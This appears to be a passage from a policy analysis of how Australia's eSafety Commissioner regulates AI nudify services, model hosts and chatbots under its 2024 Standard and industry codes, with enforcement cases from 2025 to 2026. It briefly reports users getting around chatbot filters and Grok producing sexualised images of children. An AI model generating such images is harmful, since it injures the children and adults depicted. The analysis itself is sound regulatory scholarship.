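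This could still matter a great deal for the school cases, because a nudify site that really kept out under-18s would stop a 14-year-old from making a fake of anybody, of any age. The code probably also covers more of these sites than the 2024 Standard does. Under the eSafety Commissioner's guidance for companies, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), the pornography in these codes includes simulated sex and high-impact nudity, so a site that only removes clothes would probably fall under the code even if its pictures were too mild to count under the Standard.

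### Four cases

The eSafety Commissioner's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) lists some nudify apps "without effective controls to prevent their application to children" among the services that the AI category may include. The operator of a nudify site where a student uploads a classmate's photo therefore has all the duties in section 22(3), and since March 2026 has also had to deal with users' ages. The operator could build a reliable screen for photos of children and add age checks for users. Blocking Australia would be far cheaper, and is probably the rational choice for a small operator with customers in many countries.

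A mainstream chatbot falls outside the high impact category in both the Standard and the code if its filters stop it from making sexual images and reliably block the other restricted material. Its provider still has to assess the remaining risk, and will probably end up in a low tier. Once users find a dependable way around the filters, the risk is no longer immaterial and the full list of duties applies. The sexualised images of children that Grok produced in late December 2025 are hard to reconcile with an immaterial risk. The Standard does not cover social networks, so an image generator built into one may fall under the social media code instead.

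Suppose a model host carries a general image model and a variant that a user fine-tuned on photos of one adult actress. The host's terms have to bind both uploaders to minimise the risk of child sexual exploitation material. If a report shows that the variant has produced such material, the host must investigate and act. If people use the variant only to make fake pornography of the actress, neither section 13(3) nor section 15(4) requires the host to do anything. Many of the almost 35,000 deepfake variants that Ding and colleagues cite are probably in that position.

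The Standard binds providers of services, so it does not cover a person who downloaded the variant last year and runs it at home. If the host learns that someone in Australia has used the downloaded model to make child abuse material, it has to act, but acting only prevents further downloads. Making such material is a crime, so the police can still pursue the user. If the person puts the model behind a website for others to use, they would have the same basic duties as a company, because eSafety has said that a provider can be an individual.

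### Fake nudes of adults

How the rules treat a fake image depends on what it shows and on the age of the person in it.

| What the fake image shows | 2024 Standard | Age-restricted material codes |
|---|---|---|
| A child, nude or in a sexual situation | A high impact AI service must prevent it | The 2024 Standard applies instead |
| Sexual violence against an adult | A high impact AI service must forbid it in its terms and act on breaches it learns of | The 2024 Standard applies instead |
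| An adult having sex | The ability to make it can put a service in the high impact category, but there is no duty to prevent it | Under-18s should not be able to make it |
| An adult, nude | Probably no effect | Under-18s should probably not be able to make it |

The entries for adults are less certain than the others because the Board has no guidelines for AI-generated images. But it is fairly clear that the rules generally aim to protect children shown in the pictures and children who use the services. Neither aim covers an adult user who uploads a photo of an adult colleague, and none of the duties in section 22(3) depends on whether the person in the picture agreed to it.

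A nudify service could therefore comply and keep undressing adult women without their consent, provided it checked its users' ages and reliably rejected photos of anyone under 18. If it made nude images but nothing more explicit, it might not even count as high impact under the 2024 Standard, because its controls would have dealt with the only refused material it was likely to produce.

The gap may be smaller in practice. Screening photos by age is difficult and expensive, and it would drive away some of the operator's customers. The company that eSafety warned in September 2025 had offered an option for images of schoolgirls, which suggests it had little interest in screening. When a service like that withdraws from Australia because it cannot or will not protect children, adult women are safer from it too. eSafety can therefore use the child-protection duties against services that harm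 people of all ages.

But this argument works only against operators that fail to protect children. It would not apply to a better-funded service with competent screening, and more services will be able to afford screening as age estimation gets cheaper. The new powers over nudify services that Telecompaper reported do not have this weakness, because they do not require eSafety to base its case on the risk to children.

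## Responsive regulation and the ladder of sanctions

A nudify operator will accept the duties in the 2024 Standard only if ignoring them looks worse. People have long disagreed about whether companies obey only when they fear punishment or respond better to advice and persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that a regulator needs both approaches and that the order in which it uses them matters. eSafety's enforcement policy closely resembles their model, which they developed mainly for companies that a regulator can find and visit.

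### Persuasion first

The central idea of responsive regulation is the enforcement pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and moves up only as far as it has to, through warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The base is wide because most cases should end there.

Ayres and Braithwaite had practical reasons for starting with persuasion rather than the most severe sanctions. Punishment is expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prosecutes everyone will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also teaches firms to resist by looking for loopholes, which the regulator then writes ever more specific rules to close. But persuasion alone invites abuse by firms that calculate what they can get away with. The regulator often can't tell in advance what kind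 of firm it faces, and the same managers may care about profit one day and about obeying the law the next, so starting with persuasion lets it find out without the expense of prosecution.

Part of the evidence came from interviews that Braithwaite and the legal scholar Brent Fisse held at large companies that had been through public scandals. The publicity did not cause widespread serious financial damage, but the executives cared deeply about it and generally valued a good reputation for its own sake.

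The rest of the argument comes from game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by exploiting the other's good faith but both do better by cooperating than by fighting. A good strategy in such a game is tit-for-tat, in which the regulator is lenient until the firm cheats, punishes it at once, and forgives it as soon as it complies again. A persistent cheat can therefore exploit the regulator's leniency only once.

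This works only if the two sides expect to meet again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gains 10 by cheating once and then loses 5 in every later round because the regulator treats it harshly. If each round has a one-in-two chance of being followed by another, the expected later loss is 5, so the firm is better off cheating. If the chance is four in five, the expected loss is 20, which is more than the firm gained.

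Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that a regulator with a severe sanction in reserve, which they called a "benign big gun", will seldom need to use it. The threat has to be believable, though, and its credibility can change with the government. In their account of American workplace safety, the federal agency imposed no penalties above $100,000 in Ronald Reagan's first term as president and 57 in his second. Companies in Australia have a similar reason to wonder how long the present threats will last. According to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law*, the opposition leader has promised to repeal the new law if his party wins the 2028 election.

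### Whole industries and outside watchdogs

*Responsive Regulation* contains a second pyramid, for industries instead of single firms. A government first offers an industry the chance to regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state steps in when the firm doesn't enforce them. Ordinary regulation comes next. Australian co-regulation resembles the middle stage, except that an association drafts the rules for all firms. eSafety moved up this pyramid in 2023 when it refused the code for apps and websites and wrote a standard, whereas a formal warning to one website is a move up the pyramid for single firms.

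Both pyramids depend on a fairly close relationship between regulator and industry, which is also how regulators come to serve the companies they supervise. To counter this, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism, which gives public-interest groups a formal place in the process. They thought one representative of each interest might be enough, as long as rival groups could compete for the seat.

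Their Australian example was the advertising industry's own codes, which the Trade Practices Commission, then the competition and consumer regulator, had authorised. The Australian Consumers' Association appealed, and a tribunal overturned the authorisation because the scheme made too little provision for community involvement. A child-safety group today could not challenge a registered online safety code in the same way. People and companies in Australia can complain to eSafety about a breach, and eSafety must list its directions to comply on a public register, but none of this lets them take part in negotiations between eSafety and the industry associations. Stan (2026) reported in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the replacement law also lets users sue platforms.

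### The Australian ladder

eSafety set out its approach in eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024). It generally escalates by degrees, but reserves the right to act firmly at once when the harm is severe. For codes and standards, the main steps are these:

| Step | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Informal approach | Asks the company to fix the problem | Voluntary |
| Formal warning | Records a breach of a code or standard | Compels nothing, and ignoring it carries no penalty |
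| Direction to comply | Orders the company to obey a code | Not available for standards |
| Civil penalty | A court fines the company | For codes, only after the company disobeys a direction |
| Order to stop the service | The Federal Court orders the provider to stop | Needs two contraventions in 12 months and a significant risk to community safety |

The policy also mentions court injunctions, promises that a court can enforce, and infringement notices, which let a company pay a fixed sum to avoid court. At the late-2024 rate, that sum was A$19,800 for each contravention, far below the maximum a court can impose.

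Under sections 143 and 146 of the Act, a company that breaches a code can be penalised only if it then disobeys a direction, but a company that breaches a standard can be penalised without one. The ladder for the 2024 Standard therefore has no step between a warning and the courts. eSafety can also skip the warning, because the policy does not require one before any other action. As the last row of the table shows, two breaches of a standard can support an application to stop a service, whereas a company under a code must first have disobeyed directions.

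The penalties became much heavier just before the AI rules began. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) dealt mainly with children's social media accounts, but it also raised the maximum penalty for breaching standards or disobeying directions from 500 to 30,000 penalty units. The change took effect on 11 December 2024, eleven days before the 2024 Standard. For a company, the maximum rose from A$825,000 to A$49.5 million. It has since risen to A$54.6 million, because a unit has been worth A$364 since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026).

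The sixtyfold rise is a little less dramatic than it looks, because Parliament also switched off, for these two provisions, a general rule that a company commits a new contravention every day after it misses a deadline. Under the old law, a company that ignored a direction for 60 days after its deadline could in theory have been fined the same A$49.5 million. Only a very severe court would have imposed the maximum for each day, so the new law probably does make large fines more likely.

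Delisting a site from search engines fits awkwardly on this ladder. eSafety can order a search engine to remove a link only if the link leads to class 1 material and someone has already ignored a removal notice for such material. A nudify site may show nothing illegal on its public pages, because it makes the images privately for each user. The equivalent power over app stores covers apps that help people post class 1 material, which is also a poor description of a nudify app. Under the 2021 Act, eSafety can order internet providers to block only material that shows or promotes extreme violence. Delisting a tool because of what it does therefore depends on the search engine's duties under its industry code, or on its goodwill.

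The penalties formally apply to conduct anywhere in the world, but they can be hard to collect. Courts generally don't enforce another country's fines, and an operator with no money or staff in Australia has little there to seize.

### Where the pyramid fails

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects the main criticisms of the pyramid, many of which apply to nudify services. Step-by-step escalation is a poor response to potentially catastrophic risks, because the regulator can't let the first step fail. It also works badly where regulator and firm rarely deal with each other more than once. Low fines don't deter small, itinerant operators who have no reputation to protect, and a sanction can be so drastic that nobody believes the regulator will use it.

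A website that someone can close and reopen under another name within days resembles an itinerant operator. Tit-for-tat assumes that a cheat gets away with it once, but each new name gives the same person another first chance. A regulator that always begins with persuasion gives a first chance to every new site, however many start up. Some scholars whom Baldwin and Black discuss would instead sort firms by type and start higher up the pyramid with those unlikely to respond to advice. That approach seems right for a site that advertises images of schoolgirls.

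Baldwin and Black also cite an objection of principle from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, that the pyramid matches the sanction to the firm's cooperation instead of to the harm. A service that had produced thousands of abusive images could withdraw after a warning and pay nothing, while a stubborn company could face a large fine over a minor fault. This criticism is fair if enforcement is meant to punish. It matters less if the aim is to cut off access quickly, although a victim may disagree.

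In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky tried to fix the problem of missing steps. As Baldwin and Black summarise it, their pyramid has three sides, for the state, for bodies such as trade associations, and for companies. If the state has no usable next step, those on another side can keep up the pressure. If a nudify site ignores eSafety, an app store can remove its app and a payment company can stop processing its payments, and neither needs an Australian court. The drawbacks are that several organisations with different interests have to coordinate, and that a payment company doesn't have to give the site the kind of hearing a judge would.

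Baldwin and Black argued that regulators should respond not only to a firm's cooperation but also to how the firm thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how its tools interact, how well its own system is working, and changes in any of these. The advice is demanding, but regulators of online tools most need to measure their own results, because a regulator that counts only the sites it has acted against will not notice the ones that replaced them.

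### What happened in other industries

The chemical industry provides the best-known test of a code with no regulator behind it. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical manufacturers' association later launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that members had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 with those of other chemical companies. Members improved no faster, and if anything more slowly, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. Companies chose whether to belong, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of company that joined, but the result is still hard to read as support for voluntary codes.

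In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Those plants were more likely to follow through when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or already had a poor record.

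The finding about threats complicates the case for Australia's system. eSafety's threat to write its own standards seems to have improved the text of the codes, but a company that accepts a rule under pressure may put less effort into following it. However, Short and Toffel studied individual plants, while eSafety threatened industry associations. Their finding about poor records is more directly relevant, since nudify operators start with very poor records.

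An escalating set of sanctions doesn't help with breaches that nobody finds, as British sea fishing illustrates. Catch quotas relied heavily on boats reporting their own catches. Inspectors could check only a very small share of vessels and landings, under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could say how many breaches went undetected. Baldwin and Black's account draws on a 2003 public audit and on 50 interviews they held in 2005 with environment department staff across seven areas of the department's work.

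The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns factories and boats, but it suggests that codes work under conditions like these:

- The regulator can find out whether a company is complying.
- The company expects to deal with the regulator again, and has money or a reputation to lose.
- The regulator has a sanction that it can realistically use and collect.
- Outsiders can push for action when the regulator holds back.

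The last condition has the weakest support, since it rests mainly on theory and the advertising case. The first is partly met for nudify services, because anyone can open a website and see what it offers. Testing whether the site rejects photos of children is much harder, since a failed test could produce illegal material. A large app store or chatbot company meets the second and third conditions well, but an anonymous website meets neither.

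### A toy model of a foreign provider's choice

The conditions can be turned into a small calculation. This is a toy model, and all the figures are invented. A foreign provider is breaking an Australian rule and compares its options over one year:

- **Comply.** It keeps its Australian business but pays a cost C, which includes the customers it loses by screening photos or checking ages.
- **Leave.** It blocks Australian users and loses R, its yearly profit from them.
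- **Ignore the regulator.** It keeps that profit but risks a fine F. If p is the chance that a court imposes the fine and Australia manages to collect it, the expected cost is p × F.

A provider that cares only about money will comply if C is the smallest of C, R and p × F, leave if R is the smallest, and stay without complying if p × F is the smallest. The amounts below are in millions of Australian dollars.

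| Provider | R | C | F | p | p × F | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify site, operator unknown | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | Ignore |
| Same site, operator identified | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 1 | Leave |
| Model host with few paying Australian users | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | Comply |
| Large chatbot company with an Australian office | 50 | 2 | 20 | 50% | 10 | Comply |

The nudify site switches from ignoring to leaving when p, the chance of collection, passes R ÷ F, which is 8%. If the site expected the A$49.5 million maximum, a chance of 0.8% would be enough. Under the old maximum of A$825,000, and setting aside the daily rule, the chance would have had to be about 48%. A higher maximum can therefore make up for a low chance of collection, but only if that chance isn't zero and courts impose fines near the maximum.

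No fine would make this site comply, because complying costs A$2 million and its Australian business is worth A$0.4 million. The most a fine can do is drive the site out of Australia. For small operators with expensive duties, the realistic aim of enforcement is to make them leave. If screening photos by age became cheap enough, the site might comply and stay. The adult women whom the rules leave unprotected would then be worse off than if it had left.

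Adding the third side of Gunningham and Grabosky's pyramid can change the operator's choice. Suppose the unknown operator earns A$10 million a year worldwide, and there is a 5% chance that ignoring eSafety will lead a payment company to drop the site everywhere. That adds A$0.5 million to the expected cost of ignoring eSafety, bringing the total to A$0.55 million. Leaving Australia, at A$0.4 million, is now cheaper, even though the chance of paying the fine is still only 1%. A formal warning has no legal force, but it could have this effect if payment companies and app stores read it.

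The model can also be used to estimate how much a company saves because of the extra step that codes require. If a direction to comply takes nine months to arrive, the chatbot company can put off its compliance costs of A$2 million a year until then, saving A$1.5 million without owing a penalty. Under a standard it would be liable for those nine months, but it might still wait if it expected eSafety to start with a warning and stop there once it complied. Many large companies would presumably comply earlier than this calculation favours, for the reasons Braithwaite's executives gave. Operators who hide their names lack those reasons, and if they leave, they can return under new names.

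## Enforcement against nudify services and a model host, 2025 and 2026

eSafety allowed companies a grace period under the codes and standards, which ended in June 2025. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) contains internal briefs for a Senate hearing, and according to these, eSafety set up an enforcement taskforce that month with four priorities. One was nudify services and AI models that can create child sexual exploitation material. Another was gatekeeper services, since they provide access even to apps whose makers ignore eSafety. By 20 January 2026 eSafety had issued two formal warnings under the standards and had seven formal investigations open.

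eSafety's public register, *Enforcement actions and outcomes*, listed seven actions by 20 November 2026, three of them over nudify services. The table shows all seven, plus the cases of Hugging Face and Grok, in which eSafety has published no formal finding. The "messaging standard" is the parallel standard for messaging, gaming and dating services.

| Date | Service | Rule | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
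| 20 August 2025 | OmeTV, a video chat app | Messaging standard | Formal warning | Left the app stores, then Australia |
| 2 September 2025 | Nudify services of a British company | 2024 Standard | Formal warning | Withdrew by November; back by May 2026 with a new owner and age checks |
| Announced November 2025 | Hugging Face | 2024 Standard | Informal pressure | Changed its terms |
| January 2026 | Grok | 2024 Standard | Investigation | No published finding |
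| 19 May 2026 | Nudify service with a provider in Argentina | Age-restricted material code | Direction to comply | Withdrew by 26 June, with two linked services |
| 16 June 2026 | Another nudify service | Age-restricted material code | Direction to comply | Provider promised to comply |
| 29 July 2026 | Telegram | Messaging standard | Penalty proceedings | Before the court |
| 19 August 2026 | Roblox | Messaging standard | Court-enforceable undertaking | Roblox agreed to specified changes |
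| 6 November 2026 | Unnamed service | Age-restricted material code for messaging | Published breach | No announced result |

### The warning to the British company

In eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2025), the Commissioner found that two of the company's services had each broken the 2024 Standard in four ways. The company had no systems that effectively deterred people from making child sexual exploitation material, and it had not stopped the AI from producing such material. It could not automatically detect child abuse images in the AI's outputs, and it had not given Australian users the required information about eSafety.

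The notice is short, sets no deadline and describes no tests. The only evidence eSafety described publicly was the services' own marketing and reports that students had used the services on their classmates.

Because the company had broken a standard, eSafety could have asked the Federal Court for a penalty straight away. It chose the mildest formal step instead, and the company withdrew from Australia by November, two to three months later. A site that advertised images of schoolgirls was a good candidate for a stronger first step on the enforcement pyramid, but a court case would almost certainly have taken much longer than the withdrawal did. The company paid no penalty for what its services had already done, and Karen Yeung objects to the pyramid because it allows this kind of outcome.

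eSafety (2026) disclosed in May 2026, when it announced its next case, that the three services had relaunched under a new owner with additional safety measures, including mandatory age assurance. The withdrawal had lasted about six months at most.

The reported remedy doesn't match the original breach. eSafety had warned the company because its services could produce sexual images of children. Age checks verify only the user's age, so a 40-year-old who passes could still upload a photo of a 14-year-old. The new owner may also have started to reject such photos, but eSafety has mentioned only the age checks. In the school cases, age checks may still be more useful than rejecting such photos.

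The sale may also matter legally, because a court can order a service to stop only after two contraventions within twelve months, and a new owner probably starts with none. An operator could therefore sell a service to avoid such an order, though nothing suggests that this was the reason for the sale here.

### Hugging Face's new terms

eSafety took no formal step against Hugging Face. It told the company that Australians were misusing some of the models it hosted to make child sexual exploitation material. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms for all account holders. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the wording in August 2026. According to ConductAtlas, anyone uploading content must first take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.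 This is almost word for word what section 13(3) of the 2024 Standard tells hosts to put in their terms.

It is hard to say how quickly Hugging Face responded. eSafety announced the change about eleven months after the Standard began requiring such a clause on 22 December 2024. But the version that ConductAtlas captured is dated 10 April 2025, so Hugging Face either added the clause without updating the date or made the change well before eSafety announced it.

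The clause gives eSafety something to enforce, but it is a weak barrier to abuse. A sentence in the terms will not deter someone who fine-tunes a model to undress people, and Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to *Hugging Face*, eSafety's guide for the public. The guide also mentions reports of users uploading models that can generate non-consensual material. eSafety published it before 10 December 2025, so those reports are little evidence of whether the new clause worked.

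A more serious omission is that eSafety announced only the change in Hugging Face's terms and gave no number of models removed or accounts closed. Section 15(4) obliges a host to act on a model misused in certain ways, whatever the host's terms say, and eSafety had told Hugging Face about exactly this kind of misuse. The Commissioner said publicly that Australians had used models downloaded from hosts like Hugging Face to depict real children, including survivors of abuse. The duty to act on those models had therefore very likely already begun. Without figures on removals or closures, it is unclear whether the case changed anything for people looking for abusive models.

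### The Grok investigation

In January 2026 eSafety said that reports about sexualised or exploitative images from Grok had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks. It wrote to X to ask about safeguards. The same month it opened an investigation into xAI under the 2024 Standard. It had already begun investigating X in 2025 over child sexual exploitation material on the network.

By 20 November the register had no entry for either company. That isn't necessarily a sign of reluctance, because eSafety investigated Telegram for a year before going to court. Grok is the only generative AI product from a large company that eSafety is known to have investigated under these rules. xAI has a known address, plenty of money and a reputation, all conditions for enforcement that small nudify sites don't meet. A finding in the Grok case would be better evidence of the Standard's force than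 another withdrawal by a small site.

Even a finding would cover only part of the harm. In the January brief, officials wrote that the standards and the earlier codes could not be used against systemic image abuse of adults, and that the age-restricted material codes only prevent children from accessing explicit images of adults and do not prevent the images from being generated. eSafety could still order the removal of individual images. It therefore knew about this gap in the Standard while enforcing it.

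### Two directions under an industry code

The age-restricted material code for apps and websites took effect on 9 March 2026, and eSafety used it for both of its later nudify cases. Soon afterwards it contacted an Argentina-based provider whose service was attracting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. Traffic had risen sharply over the previous six months, when the British company's services withdrew, so some of the new visitors may have been former users of those services. The provider did not reply.

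On 19 May the Commissioner issued the first direction to comply under these codes. In eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), the Commissioner classed the service as a high impact generative AI service, in the top risk tier, and found two breaches. The provider had no appropriate age checks before users could generate pornography or before they could view it. eSafety gave the provider 14 days to comply and 30 days to ask for reconsideration.

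The provider withdrew the service and two others linked to it. eSafety announced this on 26 June (MLex, *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says*, 2026), 38 days after the direction and 24 days after the 14-day deadline, though the withdrawal may have come earlier. Australians can still open the landing pages, but the content is blurred and they cannot log in. The provider has indicated that the services will stay offline until they have age checks, which suggests it plans to bring them back.

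eSafety issued its next direction to another nudify service on 16 June, for the same two breaches. This time it set a deadline, 16 July. By 26 June the company had committed to comply within three weeks. eSafety doesn't seem to have announced whether the company did.

eSafety has not explained why it used the code here instead of the 2024 Standard, which already bound both services and allows penalties without a prior order. One likely reason is that a breach of the code is easier to prove. Anyone can open a website and see that it never asks for a user's age, whereas showing that it will generate nude images of children may mean making an illegal image or waiting for a victim to report one. The code is also easier to comply with, since an operator can buy age checks from a supplier and keep operating.

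The return of the three British services suggests that an operator can add age checks and continue making fake nude images of adults without their consent. eSafety could still act against the services under the 2024 Standard if they fail to screen out photos of children.

A code is formally slower to enforce than the Standard because it requires an extra step before a penalty, but that step made little difference in these cases. eSafety also began with a warning under the Standard, and the British company took two to three months to leave, while the Argentina-based provider took at most 38 days. A direction sets a deadline and threatens penalties for missing it, so providers may find it more frightening than a warning. Three cases are too few to settle the point, and the Argentina-based provider had already ignored eSafety's earlier messages for weeks.

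### The inquiry into app stores and search engines

eSafety has one clear success with gatekeepers, though not over a generative tool. OmeTV paired strangers for live video chats, and adults used it to groom children. Its Portuguese provider ignored the formal warning of August 2025. The Commissioner then wrote to Apple and Google, pointing out that the app had broken Australian law and that the app store code required them to take appropriate action. In October eSafety announced that both had removed it, and the provider later blocked Australian access to its website too. This is close to what Gunningham and Grabosky had in mind with their three-sided pyramid.

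In June 2026 eSafety said that it was examining whether app stores and search engines were meeting their duties over nudify apps and websites. As of 20 November, its register listed no action against either kind of company, and it had announced no result. eSafety did report at the end of July that Google, following Apple, would let parents share a child's age range with the apps the child uses. It presented this mainly as support for the social media age limit. A nudify app could use this age signal to turn children away, but only if a parent had opted in and the app requested it.

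The inquiry is harder than the OmeTV case, in which eSafety could show Apple and Google a published breach by one named app. The Tech Transparency Project found about a hundred suspect apps in the two stores, and many of them are also ordinary photo editors. Establishing a breach for each one would be impractical. The app store code requires stores to be proactive, so eSafety could instead ask how they screen such apps before listing them.

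In both of its 2026 announcements, eSafety said it could issue delisting notices to search engines if the Argentina-based provider disobeyed its direction. The Act's delisting power covers only class 1 material, while the direction concerned age checks for pornography, and it isn't clear how eSafety would have connected the two. The search engine's duties under its own code look like a sounder basis, and the inquiry is examining them, among other things.

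### No penalty case over a generative tool

eSafety has not asked a court for a penalty over a generative tool under any of the codes or standards. The only provider it has taken to court under them is Telegram. In July 2026 eSafety alleged that the messaging service had failed to detect and remove terrorist videos, including footage of the 2019 Christchurch mosque shooting, and had left some material up for as long as three weeks after Australians reported it. The Australian Government's *eSafety Commissioner's enforcement action against Telegram* describes the case as the first Federal Court enforcement action under the rules on unlawful material. eSafety is seeking a penalty of up to A$54.6 million.

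The register lists no earlier formal warning to Telegram, so eSafety appears to have gone from investigation to court without one. It could have done the same with the British nudify company. Telegram says it has more than a billion users, and a penalty against it would presumably justify years of litigation, unlike a fine against a small website.

The years that court proceedings can take are a real obstacle. eSafety took X Corp. to court over a February 2023 notice requiring it to answer questions about child sexual exploitation material. It announced the case in December 2023 and the A$650,000 penalty, which X accepted, in May 2026. The notice came under a different part of the Act, and X also brought its own challenge and lost an appeal, but 29 months is still a long time to pursue an easily identified company. An anonymous nudify operator could have closed, sold or renamed its site many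 times in that period.

eSafety took an intermediate step with Roblox, the gaming platform. In 2025 Roblox promised eSafety that it would stop adults from contacting children through its chat features. In August 2026 eSafety accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from the company, covering contact between adults and children under 16 and private accounts by default. No nudify provider has given such an undertaking. The provider directed in June doesn't strictly need to, because disobeying a direction already carries a penalty. Hugging Face gave no undertaking either and was under no direction.

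AI companion services have so far faced questions but no published enforcement under the codes. In March 2026 eSafety reported on how Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI had answered its questions. Most did not refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services, and most did not warn that creating child abuse material through the service might be a crime. The unnamed service in the November 2026 entry had not carried out risk assessments or given eSafety its risk profile when asked. That code covers messaging, gaming and dating services, among others, and eSafety's entry doesn't give the type of service, so it could be a companion chatbot or a service with no AI.

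### The claim about the seven most used services

On 26 June 2026 eSafety said that the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia had all withdrawn or taken measures to comply. The total matches the three services from the British company, three from the May case and one from the June case. Three had reopened with age checks, three were closed until they had them, and one had promised to act by a deadline three weeks away. Readers could easily take the statement to mean that all seven had stopped offering nudification in Australia, but at least three were operating there again.

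eSafety has described its traffic figure for the British company inconsistently. It reported the 100,000 a month as visitors in September 2025, as visits in November and as views in the January brief. It attributed them to two services in September and January and to three in November. A person who opens a site five times counts as one visitor but five visits, so the wording affects any estimate of how many people used these tools.

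eSafety also said that Australians had previously visited the seven services "hundreds of thousands of times a month". The published figures are 100,000 for the British services and 50,000 for the main service in the May case, up from nearly 40,000 in March. The remaining services would have to supply at least another 50,000 to reach 200,000, which is possible. But the figures come from different periods, and if users moved from the British services to the one in Argentina, adding them together counts some of the same people twice. eSafety has published neither its ranking nor the source of its traffic data. Whether total use fell is a separate question, and these figures cannot answer it.

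### Why eSafety does not name the services

eSafety has withheld the names of all the nudify services it has acted against, to avoid promoting them or alerting potential offenders. On the register, the reason is "public safety grounds". It did name OmeTV, although that app was dangerous too and a name could in principle have helped predators find it. Naming OmeTV had an obvious benefit, since parents could look for it on a child's phone. With a nudify site, the child who learns the name may be the one who uses it.

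This argument is reasonable, and strongest at the start of a case, while the site is open to everyone. A national news story naming a free tool that makes fake nude images of classmates would reach many students who had never thought of looking for one. The argument is weaker for adults determined to find such a tool, since the services were already among the most visited in the country and people evidently found them without help. Once a service has blocked Australians, naming it in Australia does less harm, though people elsewhere could still use it and it may reopen to Australians.

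Because of this secrecy, nobody outside eSafety can readily check whether the seven services were really the most used, whether the blocks work, or whether the relaunched services reject photos of children. Nor can outsiders easily notice if the same operator opens another site under a new name, which is the most predictable way around a regulator that acts on one service at a time. Most of what the public knows about the outcomes comes from eSafety, which has an interest in showing that its enforcement works. Its account may still be true, and it did disclose the unflattering fact that the British services had returned.

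Payment companies, web hosts and app stores also can't drop a site based on a notice that doesn't name it. eSafety can write to them privately, as it wrote to Apple and Google about OmeTV, and it may have done this about some nudify services without disclosing it.

eSafety could let others check the claim about the seven services without publishing their names. It could give the names in confidence to researchers or the Auditor-General, who could then test the age checks and the traffic figures. It could also publish when each service withdrew or returned, the source of the visit counts, and whether a relaunched service blocks photos of children. These details would not identify anyone or help a student find a nudify site.

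## Whether access to the tools fell

eSafety's enforcement could have affected four different quantities, and its announcements tend to run them together. They are the number of services that withdrew, the number of visits those services lost, the total use that Australians make of all such tools, and the number of victims. A fall in one doesn't guarantee a fall in the next, because users can switch to another service and one persistent user can harm many people.

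The number of services affected is better documented than the visits lost or the number of victims. In October 2026 eSafety told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that eight of the most widely used nudify services had withdrawn from Australia or brought in age restrictions and stricter standards, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). That is one more than in June, and both figures combine services that closed with services that reopened. The visits lost can't be calculated from eSafety's published traffic figures, which all predate the withdrawals, and nobody seems to have published an Australian total for all the tools. The statistics include victims only when someone reports an image.

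### Australian traffic before and after

eSafety reported that Australian visits to the Argentine provider's main service grew to nearly 40,000 in March 2026, after the British company's services, which had received about 100,000 visits, withdrew. This is the closest thing to before-and-after data, but eSafety did not say that users had moved from the British services to the Argentine one.

The Argentine service had picked up at most 40% of the lost visits by March, even if it had no Australian visitors before the withdrawal and every new visit came from a former user of the British services. It presumably had some Australian visitors already, so the true share is lower. This limit covers only one service, and others may have gained more.

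One site's growth is also poor evidence of displacement. Indicator, a publication that tracks these sites, reported in *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) that the main address of the service Clothoff had 1.98 million visits worldwide in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Combined traffic to ten leading sites grew by only 4% over about the same period. Traffic to one site can evidently double without a regulator's involvement while the total barely changes.

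Some of the apparently lost visits may also continue through a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes a connection appear to come from another country. When the pornography company Aylo blocked Australians from its sites in March 2026, one free VPN app rose from 40th to third in the Australian download chart and another rose from 174th to 19th, according to The Nightly's *How are Aussies watching pornhub?*. Chart positions don't give the number of users, and most of these people presumably wanted ordinary pornography. But someone who has installed a VPN can also use it to open a blocked nudify site, and traffic firms will probably record that visit as foreign.

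### How large the market is

The largest recent count is in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). In March 2026 the institute, a British research charity, found 181 websites that turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexualised image or video. Using estimates from the traffic firm SimilarWeb, it put their combined audience at 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, with more than 9 million visiting one site.

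The institute looked only for sites that turn up in ordinary web searches, so it says the true number is probably much higher. The total also leaves out Telegram, where the institute found at least 36 bots that make such images. But the count may also be too broad, because it includes face-swap sites, video generators and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, and people also visit those for harmless reasons.

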